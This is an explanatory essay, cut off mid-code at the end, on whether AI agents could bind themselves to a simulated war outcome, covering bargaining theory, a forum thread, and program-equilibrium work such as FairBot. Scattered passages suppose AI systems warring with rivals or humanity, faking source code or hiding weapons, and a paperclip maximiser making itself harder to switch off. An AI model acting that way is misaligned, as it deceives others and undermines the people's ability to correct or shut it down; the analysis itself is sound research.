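# Can AI agents bind themselves to a simulated or predicted war outcome?

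## Why the loser might not honour a result

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so two parties heading for one have a reason to look for a less destructive way to settle their dispute. They could simulate the war, ask a forecaster who would win, draw lots or hold a small contest, and then divide whatever they were disputing according to the result. An *outcome procedure* is any agreed method whose result settles a dispute in place of fighting. The idea is especially appealing for AI systems, which may one day be able to model a war in detail and to show a rival their own workings in ways that governments cannot.

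The loser of a simulated war still has its real army and may refuse to accept the result. Within a country, a court can make the loser of a lawsuit pay, but nobody has that power over two states, or over two AI systems strong enough to fight a war. The procedure therefore depends on the parties' commitments to honour the result. A *commitment* is a restriction that an agent places now on what it will do later, and it is *credible* if the other party has sufficient reason to believe that the agent will keep it.

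### What a war is worth

Political scientists usually approach the question through the bargaining model of war. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) set out the version that most later work starts from. It treats war as a lottery in which each side has some probability of winning the whole prize and suffers losses from the fighting whether it wins or not.

Take a resource worth 100. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 15. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Those values add up to only 70, because the fighting burns 30. Any division that gives A more than 45 and less than 75 therefore leaves both sides better off than a war. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and the c's are the two sides' costs. Its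 width is just the two costs added together, so there is always some range as long as fighting costs something. (Fearon assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize finely. The second assumption will matter below.)

This makes war between rational parties puzzling. Both would rather have one of the deals between 45 and 75 than fight, so the lack of a world government to stop them isn't enough to explain a war. An explanation has to show what keeps them from reaching such a deal, or from keeping it. Fearon thinks only two explanations work.

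One reason is *private information*, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so if they disagree about who would win, one of them must know something that the other doesn't. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. A still puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, so it won't take less than 45. B has a weapon that A has never heard of and puts its own chance at 75 percent, so it won't take less than 60. Those demands add up to 105, so no split satisfies both. With these losses, that happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 130 percent.

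The parties can also agree on the odds and still fight, because A doesn't know how much a war would hurt B. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 5 or 35, and A gets to make one demand. If A demands 65, B gives way in both cases. If A demands 95, B gives way when its cost is 35 and fights when its cost is 5. War is worth 45 to A, so the higher demand is worth ½ × 95 + ½ × 45 = 70 on average. That is more than 65, so A does better by accepting an even chance of a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

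A won't simply believe what B says about its own costs, because A knows that B would say whatever got it the better offer, true or not. Sometimes disclosure is also dangerous. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance if the attack began at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses than Russia had about Japan, but it couldn't correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack might well have ruined it. Anyone who wants to simulate a war in advance needs these facts as inputs.

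Fearon's other explanation doesn't require either side to have secrets. A *commitment problem* exists when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each prefers living in peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because the one who is cheated may not survive to deal again.

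The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose A wins 80 percent of the time if it attacks first and only 40 percent of the time if B does. A now needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 45 to leave A alone, which makes 110. Every division between 45 and 75 still beats a war that both start at the same moment, and yet none of them is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this extreme. He thinks they more often narrow the range and so make the other causes of war worse. (A shift of power after the deal can create a commitment problem too.)

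*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this analysis to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. It keeps Fearon's two causes and adds a third, miscoordination. The central case of miscoordination is *incompatible commitments*, two binding demands that no outcome can satisfy together. If A has bound itself to fight unless it gets 70, and B has bound itself to fight unless it gets 50, they fight because both keep their word, even if they know everything about each other's forces. Rational agents can make incompatible commitments because each has to choose its own without being sure of the other's.

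Clifton and colleagues believe that the three causes cover every way expected-utility maximisers can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative, apart from a few implausible cases. In one such case, two agents settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one is available. In another, an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears meeting somebody who punishes cooperators. Clifton and colleagues treat preferences separately. A spiteful agent, which counts the other side's losses as a gain, finds war less bad than its own material losses would suggest, so there are fewer deals it prefers to fighting.

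### When a loser complies

Now suppose A and B have run an outcome procedure and have the result in front of them. Each can accept what the result leaves it. Or it can break the deal and fight, in which case it gets its value of war, less any penalty for the breach, such as a forfeited deposit or lost trade. A party therefore honours a result if

r ≥ w − k

where r is what the result leaves that party, w is what war is worth to it and k is the penalty. Fearon's condition for a peace that holds without a sheriff is the case in which k is zero.

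The numbers come out very differently for a division of the resource and for a lottery in which the winner takes all of it.

| Result | A gets (war: 45) | B gets (war: 25) | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60/40 division | 60 | 40 | none |
| Lottery, A wins | 100 | 0 | above 25, on B |
| Lottery, B wins | 0 | 100 | above 45, on A |

(At exactly 25 or 45 the loser is indifferent, so a deal that relies on the penalty should set it a little higher.)

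If A wins the lottery with probability 0.6, both the lottery and the division give A 60 and B 40 on average, which is 15 more for each than a war. Both sides would therefore sign either deal. After signing the division, both still prefer it to war. But once the lottery is drawn, the loser expects to do better by fighting. The stronger side needs a heavier penalty to deter it from doing so, because it expects more from a war, and this is a problem if it is also harder to punish.

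The value w is what war is worth to the loser after it sees the result, so a result that changes the loser's estimate of its chances also changes w. Drawing lots doesn't change B's 40 percent chance of winning a real war, but a simulation might change B's estimate of that chance. If B studied its simulated defeat and came to believe that its real chance was only 10 percent, war would be worth −5 to B, and B would hand over the whole prize even with no penalty for refusing. With a cost of 15, any party that puts its own chance at 15 percent or less would do the same. But if a simulation only confirms the 60 percent chance that both sides already gave A, and then picks a winner at those odds, it has the same effect on compliance as a lottery.

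Parties sometimes choose winner-takes-all because the prize can't be divided. Clifton and colleagues give the example of two countries fighting over a holy site. The countries might prefer to allocate it at random, but after the draw, the loser has no reason to concede unless it is already committed to honouring the result.

Fearon listed indivisible issues as a possible third explanation of war but didn't find it very convincing, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to hand out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation. Even if the prize can't be divided, a free lottery with the same odds as the war gives both sides more than the war would (here 60 and 40, against 45 and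 25). So a better deal exists, but the parties can't commit to it. Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if their chances are about the same in each, but arbitration is little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

I think Powell is right about this, and the compliance condition shows why: nothing in the holy-site case is missing except k.

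Side payments can partly replace a penalty. If A wins the site and immediately pays B 25, or B wins it and pays A 45, the loser has as much as it could expect from fighting. A then ends up with either 75 or 45, so the lottery decides only who gets the remaining 30 units. But the loser must be willing to accept money for a holy site. Hassner, whom Powell cites, argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that this belief makes disputes over them harder to settle.

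### What changes if the parties are machines

The arithmetic is the same whether or not A and B are states, but an AI agent might have ways to bind itself that a state doesn't. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until they understood which commitments were in place. An agent whose behaviour follows from its code could show the code. Two AGIs could also build a *successor agent*, a system that acts in their place with the goal of carrying out the treaty. A government can't do anything very similar. It can publish its constitution, but nobody can tell from the text what its leaders will do after losing a lottery.

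*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses how an AGI might rewrite its own utility function, the measure of what it wants, to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening. Such an agent can build the penalty from the condition above into itself. If A makes itself dislike breaking a treaty as much as it would dislike losing 50, it will give up the resource after losing the lottery, because breaking the treaty would be worth 45 − 50 to it, which is less than zero. The change gives B a reason to trust A only if B can see it, so Miller and colleagues say that the utility function of such an AGI would have to be at least partly observable.

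There are several reasons to doubt that these abilities would keep the peace. Clifton and colleagues point out that building a more transparent successor may take time that a system in a close race can't spare. Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or scrutinise an opponent. For very complex systems, the only way to find out how willing they are to fight may be to run simulations of them that need a lot of computing power. Partial progress could even do harm, because an agent may be tempted to make more threats once its commitments are more believable. And if the two sides make incompatible commitments, being able to commit more firmly doesn't help.

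In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AGI and humanity, and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between them. Some of his reasons would presumably also make it hard for two AI systems to assess each other. There is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, developers have little insight into how trained systems pursue their goals, and such systems often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. But the two systems wouldn't necessarily fight, since they could share this ignorance without disagreeing. Goldstein considers this objection and answers it mainly by pointing to differences between humans and machines. They may analyse data differently, and humans may be overconfident because they don't take AI systems seriously as opponents. Two machines with similar training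 would probably have less of this problem. They would still have an incentive to bluff, and Goldstein expects bluffing to have more effect where capabilities are hard to measure.

Goldstein describes two commitment problems between humans and AI systems. The first is that AI capabilities may grow fast and in jumps, so that a bargain made today no longer reflects each side's chances of winning later. This also applies between two AI systems, and may be worse there because either side could make the jump. The second is a lack of focal points, the conspicuous lines (a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians) that enemies use to keep a war limited. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return for their own. This may be less of a problem between two AI systems that both depend on data centres, since they would have the same kind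 of thing to lose.

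## The proposal to settle a war by simulating it

In June 2017, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, suggested such a procedure for AI systems. The comment was part of a discussion of a short essay, *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (cousin_it, 2017), which argues that an AI negotiating with another AI and an AI about to rewrite itself face the same difficulty, because each has to trust a mind it can't fully understand.

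In the comments, one person claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents will fight, because either could send fake source code, which makes destroying the other safer than trusting it. A second commenter replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in proportion. A third objected that this ignored both of Fearon's causes of war, private information and commitment problems. The second commenter then proposed that two AIs that want to fight could agree on a procedure to predict the result, such as "war in 1% of the universe, or simulated war", and precommit to accept its outcome.

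The proposer wasn't sure this was right, and added that bargaining is very tricky and that there had been almost no progress on it for a decade. Someone else complained that the argument sounded like saying that rational agents never betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma as long as they can talk. The proposer accepted the comparison but set a high bar for "sufficiently rational", which included being able to precommit. That makes the claim much weaker than it sounds, since the definition excludes any agent that can't bind itself. Any real pair of systems would still need a way to bind themselves and a way to predict the war's outcome.

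### Two sides that both expect to win

Suppose again that the resource is worth 100 and war would cost each side 15. This time A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6. A therefore expects war to be worth 65, and B expects it to be worth 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the resource satisfies both. Now suppose they run a simulation many times, A wins 60 percent of the runs, and both sides believe that figure. They can again agree on any deal that gives A between 45 and 75. If they divide the resource in proportion to the simulated odds, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

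Their disagreement makes both sides more willing to commit to the simulation in advance. A expects the simulation to confirm its own estimate and so expects to receive 80, while B expects to receive 60. Each thinks it will do 15 better than in a war. Their expectations add up to 140 when there is only 100 to divide, so at least one side will receive less than it expected, and with a result of 60/40 both do.

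If neither changes its mind after seeing the result, the deal fails, because A has 60 and thinks a war is worth 65, while B has 40 and thinks a war is worth 45. But the simulation doesn't have to convince them completely. A will settle for 60 once it puts its chance of winning at 75 percent or less, and B will settle for 40 once it puts its chance at 55 percent or less, so each has to move only five points. An agent that averages its old estimate with the simulated one would need to give the simulation a quarter of the weight.

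Under a proportional division, an agent will in general comply if its own estimate of its chances of winning exceeds the simulated figure by no more than the damage it would suffer in a war, here 15 points. A crude simulation can therefore replace a very destructive war more easily than a less destructive one.

Holding the parties to the result is harder if they run the simulation once and the winner takes everything. If they keep their original beliefs, B will abide by a defeat only if the penalty for breaking the agreement is above 45, and A only if it is above 65. Both thresholds are 20 higher than when the parties agreed on the odds. A single defeat also gives the loser little reason to revise its beliefs, because an agent that expects to win 80 percent of such wars expects to lose one in five.

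Some comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* discuss whether rational agents could keep disagreeing. One commenter said that Aumann's agreement theorem, under which rational agents can't agree to disagree, requires them to have the same prior probabilities and the same information. (The theorem actually requires their estimates to be common knowledge, rather than identical information.) The reply was that AIs could share all their information, and that a trick called "probability as caring" would handle differences in their priors. For example, an agent that thinks a coin has a 90 percent chance of landing heads makes the same choices as one that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads.

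Applied to the war, the trick lets A describe B as agreeing that A has an 80 percent chance of winning, but caring six times as much about the worlds in which B would win. This may help two AIs write down a joint plan, but it can't stop the war. The new description is equivalent to the old one, so B makes the same choices and still refuses anything below 45. Only evidence that changes what B expects from fighting can lower that demand.

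### Choosing the simulator

The proposal takes a sentence to state, but carrying it out involves five steps:

1. The parties agree on a simulator.
2. Each supplies true information about its forces.
3. Somebody runs the simulation.
4. The parties read off a result.
5. They carry it out.

Two reasonable models of combat can predict different winners for the same armies. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple ones during the First World War. In the first, every soldier or tank can aim at any enemy, and an army's strength is the effectiveness of each one times the square of their number. In the second, they fire blindly into the area where the enemy is, and strength is effectiveness times number. Suppose A has 100 tanks and B has 60, but each of B's tanks is twice as effective. A wins under the first model, with a strength of 10,000 to B's 7,200, but B wins under the second, with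 120 to A's 100.

| Model | A's strength | B's strength | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed fire | 1 × 100² = 10,000 | 2 × 60² = 7,200 | A wins with about 53 tanks left |
| Area fire | 1 × 100 = 100 | 2 × 60 = 120 | B wins with 10 tanks left |

A will argue for the first model and B for the second, and neither needs to lie about its tanks to do so. A serious simulator would involve thousands of such choices, including who attacks first. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, A's chance of winning was 40 points higher if it struck first than if B did, so the choice of who strikes first in the simulator would be worth 40 units of the resource.

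The parties would struggle to settle the argument by testing which simulator is more accurate, because there are too few comparable wars to test them on. Suppose one simulator gives the side in A's position a 60 percent chance of winning and another gives it 80 percent. To tell which is right, with a one-in-twenty risk of error either way, they would need the results of about fifty comparable wars, and there have been no wars between AI systems. A and B could still test parts of a simulator separately, such as how fast a factory can replace losses or how often one system finds a security flaw in the other's software, but how the parts combine in a war would remain a matter of judgement.

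Past failures of prediction don't show that accurate simulation is impossible. Russia misjudged Japan in 1904 partly because it lacked facts that the Japanese had. Predicting a war would be easier for a simulator with both sides' information than it was for either general staff. It is hard to say how much easier, because rivals on the verge of war don't normally pool their secrets to make a forecast.

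Another difficulty gets worse as the parties get smarter. If A and B can predict what a simulator will show, choosing the simulator is the same as choosing the division. A rejects every simulator that would give it less than 65 and B rejects every one that would give it less than 45, so no simulator is acceptable to both and the disagreement remains. The procedure can resolve it only if they commit to a simulator while they are still uncertain of its output and each still hopes the result will prove it right. Secret inputs would keep the output uncertain, at least until the parties have to supply them.

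If the parties compromise between two simulators, each has an incentive to nominate an extreme one. Suppose A nominates a simulator that gives it 80, B nominates one that gives A 40, and they take the average, which is 60. If A knows in advance that they will average, it should nominate one that gives it 100, and B should nominate one that gives A as little as possible. Tossing a coin between the two nominees creates the same incentive. The parties could limit it by admitting only simulators that reproduce the results of past wars reasonably well, but then they have to agree on which past wars are relevant.

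The proposer saw a version of this problem. The third commenter had wanted someone to model the whole situation as an extensive-form game, a tree of every move each player could make, and solve it. The proposer asked what would happen if the two AIs used different trees, and nobody in the discussion had an answer.

### Supplying true inputs

A simulation takes each side's claims about its strength as given, so somebody has to check the claims that a real war would test. Under a proportional division, B gains one unit for every percentage point that exaggeration adds to its apparent chance of winning. One commenter worried that the weaker side would fake the size of its army, and mentioned wooden missiles at a North Korean parade.

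Real weapons that a side has kept secret are a harder case. Suppose B has one that raises its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent. If B leaves the weapon out of the simulation, B receives 40 and can then attack with a 60 percent chance of winning, which is worth 45. If B declares it, B receives 60, so B would rather declare it, provided that A honours the result.

But A has now seen the weapon. Suppose A can work out a defence that puts B's real chance of winning back to 40 percent. The deal leaves A with 40, but a war is now worth 45 to it, so A attacks. B should have foreseen this and kept the weapon secret.

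The commenters reached the same point in an imaginary dialogue. A says it has an advantage and wants a larger share, B asks for proof, and A replies that the proof would squander the advantage. B then offers to agree on a way of checking the claim and to precommit to giving A more if the check succeeds. This is a sensible answer, and researchers have since formalized this kind of protected disclosure. Commenters then objected that telling B an advantage exists already gives B something to look for. They also objected that the advantage might be a way to cheat on precommitments, in which case no deal that relies on precommitment can safely reward A for revealing it.

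The commenter who had brought up Fearon offered a more general worry as an amateur's hunch. If two agents know so little about each other that they fight rather than bargain, they may also know too little to agree to exchange information. The commenter suggested checking this with a small game in which one player's cost of war is known only to that player, and the players can agree to reveal information before they bargain.

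The earlier example, in which A demands 95 and has to fight if B's hidden cost is 5 rather than 35, is close to that game, except that the uninformed side makes the demand. Suppose B can choose to prove its cost beforehand, and A promises to demand only 60 if B proves that its cost is 5. If B's cost is 5, it offers the proof, because it then gets 40, whereas war is worth only 35 to it. If B stays silent, A concludes that its cost is 35, demands 95 and gets it. A's average payoff rises from 70 to 77.5, and they never fight.

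So the hunch is wrong for this game, provided that B can prove its cost, A keeps its promise once it has seen the proof, and giving the proof does B little damage. Avoiding the war saves the two sides a total of 20 (15 for A and 5 for B). If giving the proof would do B more than 20 worth of lasting damage, for example because other rivals would learn from it too, A can't compensate B for it, and they fight. The hunch therefore looks right for secrets that are very valuable compared with the cost of the war.

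Faked source code poses the same kind of problem, where the secret is the agent's intentions. One side of the thread was confident that superintelligences would find a way to prove their rationality to each other, and the other was equally confident that anything able to produce such a proof could also forge it. The answer depends on whether checking or forging gets easier as agents become more capable, and neither side gave an argument about that. One participant pointed out that an AI that builds another AI inside its own test environment can inspect it in detail. An AI doesn't have that advantage with a rival's code.

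If the parties know in advance that a simulation will decide the matter, this can give them a reason to arm, even if all the inputs are honest. One commenter gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If its share depends on how hard it would be to turn off, it has a reason to make itself harder to turn off, and an arms race follows. Suppose that spending 5 units on weapons would raise a side's simulated chance of winning by 10 points. Each side gains by spending them, but if both do, the odds stay at 60/40 and they have wasted 10 units between them. A reply in the thread was that the AIs would bargain over what each *could* build, so neither would need to build it. That works if they settle everything at once, before either has had time to arm. If they expect to run a new simulation for each new dispute, and only weapons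 that exist count as inputs, the incentive to arm remains.

Delay matters for a similar reason. One commenter expected the weaker side to drag out the negotiations if it was gaining strength, and the simulation's inputs would go out of date as it did. The 15-point tolerance applies here too, so after a 60/40 division, B is content with its 40 percent until its real chance of winning passes 55 percent.

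### Running it and reading the result

Random variation between runs is easy to reduce by running the simulation more times, but this doesn't correct errors in the model itself. The share of runs that A wins will typically be off by about five percentage points with 100 runs, and by about half a point with 10,000.

Simulating the choices of the two sides is harder. Wars usually end when one side decides to stop because it is suffering. If each AI plays its own side in a simulation, it can fight on past the point where it would really have surrendered, because its losses aren't real. A side that would give in early in a real war then looks much stronger than it is. The simulator could instead model each AI's willingness to accept losses, but that is private information, which each side has a reason to misstate.

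The proposer's other suggestion, a real war in 1 percent of the universe, partly avoids this because the losses are real. If they shrink in proportion, each side's losses in the small war are only 0.15. The two sides also don't need to agree on models of combat. But the small war produces one result rather than a set of odds, and repeating it often enough to estimate the odds would gradually turn it into the full war. Each side would also be tempted to hold back its best weapons, because using them in the small war would warn the other side before the large one.

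Sparta and Argos tried something like this around 545 BCE. Both claimed Thyrea, which lay between the two cities and which Sparta had recently occupied. As Bayliss recounts in *The Battle of Champions*, they agreed that 300 picked men from each side would fight for it while both armies withdrew, since soldiers who stayed to watch might join in. Three of the 600 were alive at nightfall: the Argives Alcenor and Chromios, and the Spartan Othryades.

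According to Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by Godley, 1920), the two Argives thought they had won and ran home to Argos. Othryades stripped the Argive dead, carried their arms to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies came back the next day, the Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived, and the Spartans claimed it because the Argives had fled while Othryades had stayed. They argued and then fought, and many died on both sides before the Spartans won.

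The contest killed 597 men, which Bayliss estimates was perhaps 5 percent of the two cities' male citizens, and it didn't prevent the battle it was meant to replace. Herodotus was writing about a century later, so the details deserve some caution, especially the last man guarding the field, which seems a little too neat. But the quarrel he describes is plausible, because counting survivors and holding the field are both ordinary ways to decide who won, and the two cities apparently hadn't chosen between them beforehand.

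A clear result might not have bound the loser either, but the ambiguity made things worse in two ways. A contest that ends with two men against one is weak evidence of who would win the next battle, so neither side had much reason to lower its estimate of its own chances. Each city could also march to war while insisting that the other had broken the agreement. If the penalty for a breach is losing the trust of allies and trading partners, they have to be able to tell who committed it, so an ambiguous result makes the penalty smaller for both sides.

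A simulated war could easily end the same way, with A's forces holding the territory and B's forces larger and still intact. The parties can reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand what division follows from every possible final position, and by avoiding rules under which a small difference in interpretation decides everything. If A reads the simulation as giving it 62 percent and B reads it as giving A 58 percent, a proportional division leaves them disputing 4 units, and neither would give up 15 to win those. If the rule gives everything to whoever "won", a disagreement about what that word means puts all 100 units in dispute, as happened at Thyrea.

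### Carrying it out

Suppose both sides accept the simulation's result that A would win 60 percent of the time. If they divide the resource 60/40, neither has a reason to fight. But suppose they instead let a single run of the simulation decide who gets the whole resource, and A secretly plans to fight if it loses, while B will keep its word. A then gets the resource without a war 60 percent of the time and a war worth 45 the rest of the time, for an average of 78. B gets nothing 60 percent of the time and a war worth 25 the rest of the time, for an average of 10. B would do better to fight at the start, which is worth 25 to it. So B won't sign if it suspects that A has this plan, and A then loses the benefit of the procedure even if B's suspicion is mistaken.

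In the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one person argued that the parties would need a neutral arbiter that knew everything about both and controlled all the relevant resources. On this view they would have to build something like a merged superintelligence just to begin bargaining. (Another comment describes how two AIs might merge in this way, by jointly building a new AI and handing everything over to it.)

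This objection requires the arbiter to have both control and knowledge, and the requirement for control seems too strong. An arbiter that holds deposits needs only enough to outweigh what a party would gain from a breach. In the example where both sides stay as optimistic as they were at the start, the 60/40 division requires a deposit of a little over 5 from each, though A's deposit rises to 65 if the winner takes all. The requirement for knowledge is harder to relax. A deposit of 5 doesn't deter a party with a hidden army that could easily win the war or take the deposit back by force, so the arbiter has to be fairly sure that no such army exists.

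Deposits also don't work on a party that would lose everything by complying. When the proposer said that rational agents would trade resources instead of fighting, someone replied that this wouldn't work if the "resource" was one agent's head on a plate. If the result requires an AI to be switched off, the AI loses its deposit whether or not it complies, so the deposit gives it no reason to comply unless it cares about what happens after it is gone.

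The third commenter also noticed that Fearon's model treats each state as a single decision-maker, and saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would be one. If the part of A that decides on war would receive the gains while other parts bore the losses, it would value the war at 60 instead of 45. A 60/40 division would leave it indifferent between war and the deal, which would remove the 15 points of tolerance for an inaccurate simulation. That part would break the deal if it thought A's real chance of winning was even slightly better than the simulation had shown.

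## Programs that read each other's code before acting

B refuses to sign because it can't rule out that A plans to fight after losing. If programs make both sides' decisions, each side could read the other's program and look for such a plan. Game theorists study this as a *program game*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

The surprise-attack example is a good test, because ordinary promises are worth so little there. Suppose a simulation has awarded A 60 and B 40, and each side can now honour the division or attack. As before, A's chance of winning is 80 percent if only A attacks, 40 percent if only B does and 60 percent if both do, so the payoffs (A's first) are:

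| | B honours | B attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A honours | 60, 40 | 25, 45 |
| A attacks | 65, 5 | 45, 25 |

A gains 5 by attacking if B honours the division and 20 if B attacks, and B's gains are the same. So both attack and get 45 and 25, when honouring the division would have given them 60 and 40. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

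Each side could commit to honouring the division if and only if the other does, but both peace and war would be consistent with those commitments. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that if one player commits to matching the other and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. Their everyday example is two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. They avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action, which a program can do by reading the other program's code.

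### Matching an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Suppose A and B both submit it. If B switches to another program, A's program attacks, and B gets at most 25 instead of 40. If A switches, it gets at most 45 instead of 60. Neither side can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The two sides keep the peace without a court, even if they never deal with each other again.

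The weakness of this program is that any difference in the code leads to war, even one that doesn't change what the code does. If A's version has an extra space, the two sides go to war and destroy 30 units. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives another example. One author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". These mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because the wording differs.

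Parties to a treaty could agree beforehand on the exact code. But that code has to include everything that decides whether a system attacks, and rival AI systems built by different developers won't share all of it. Accepting less than an exact match is risky too. Oesterheld remembers an early programming tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

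### Proving that the other side will comply

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In the running example, A's program honours the division if it finds a proof that B's program will do so too. The proof is written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. An extra space in B's code doesn't matter, because it doesn't change what the program does.

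FairBot never honours a deal that its opponent breaks, provided that the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which derives FairBot's cooperation again, states this assumption explicitly.)

When two FairBots meet, both find the proofs they need, even though each search depends on the other. A's program needs a proof about B's program, whose action depends on whether it finds a proof about A's. Both searches succeed because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

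A consistent system of this kind can't prove, for every statement P, that if P has a proof in the system, then P is true, even though this only says that the system's proofs are reliable. When P is "0 = 1", the claim amounts to saying that 0 = 1 has no proof. By proving it, the system would prove itself free of contradictions, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent system of this kind.

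Now write *a* for "A's program honours the division" and *b* for "B's program honours the division". Barasz and colleagues' argument goes as follows:

1. A's code guarantees that if *b* has a proof, *a* is true. B's code guarantees that if *a* has a proof, *b* is true.
2. So if *a* and *b* both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "*a* and *b*" gives a proof of each.
4. So if "*a* and *b*" has a proof, it is true. The formal system can check all of this from the two programs' code.
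5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "*a* and *b*".
6. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both honour the division.

This argument holds even if the programs have different text or are written in different programming languages. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but a version that only checks proofs up to a certain length still works if the limit is high enough. A and B can use different limits.

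Two programs will attack each other if each is written to honour the division unless it can prove that the other will attack. Löb's theorem applies equally to good and bad actions, so the programs prove that they will attack each other and act on that proof. Adopting this rule in a treaty would therefore be a mistake, although its presumption of innocence might appeal to someone drafting one.

Presuming innocence is also dangerous if only one side does it. Suppose A uses FairBot and B uses the more trusting program, with the same limit on proof length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) listed the outcome of this match among ten open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved it for a particular formal system. FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates,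 so A would get 65 and B would get 5.

Their argument uses the fact that swapping "honour" and "attack" everywhere in one program produces the other. The two labels have no meaning in the formal system beyond being different, so the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. FairBot can't honour while the other program attacks, so FairBot must attack while the other honours. Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

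Barasz and colleagues dislike that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. In the running example, A could get 65 instead of 60 by attacking such a program. They prefer a variant called PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This is difficult when the opponent is FairBot, because PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's own proof search would fail, so Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use a slightly stronger formal system. Duclaux and colleagues found that if both programs can only look at proofs up to a certain length, the outcome of some matches depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs of failure have to be. For a peace treaty, the plain FairBot seems preferable, since the extra test only adds the chance to attack a harmless opponent.

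### Running the other program

A's program could run B's program and copy its decision, instead of proving what that decision will be. But if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies its decision.

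Suppose ε is 0.01 and both sides use this program. At each level of simulation, there is a 1 percent chance that the program stops simulating and honours the division. This eventually happens, after about 99 nested simulations on average. Each level then copies the answer from the level below, all the way to the top. Since the first answer is always "honour", both sides always honour the division. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

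An opponent that always attacks can exploit this program slightly. If B submits a program that always attacks, A still honours the division one time in a hundred. On those occasions A gets 25 instead of 45, so its average falls from 45 to 44.8. B's average rises from 25 to 25.2, still far below the 40 it would get by complying. In this example B has no reason to cheat until ε reaches 0.75. A smaller ε protects A better but requires more computation. The parties could avoid some of that computation by first analysing the code to establish that the whole chain must end in "honour".

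A dispute among three AI systems is harder to handle than one between two. If each program runs both of the others, every simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every simulation stops at the same point. Without a shared sequence, a player can defect with a small probability and hope that the other two don't both detect it. Their simulations use different random numbers, so one may detect the defection and punish it while the other does not.

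### The treaty as a program

The commitment "honour the simulated result if and only if the other program does" can now be written out. The proof-based version is:

```
TREATY(other):
    look through all proofs of up to N symbols for a proof that
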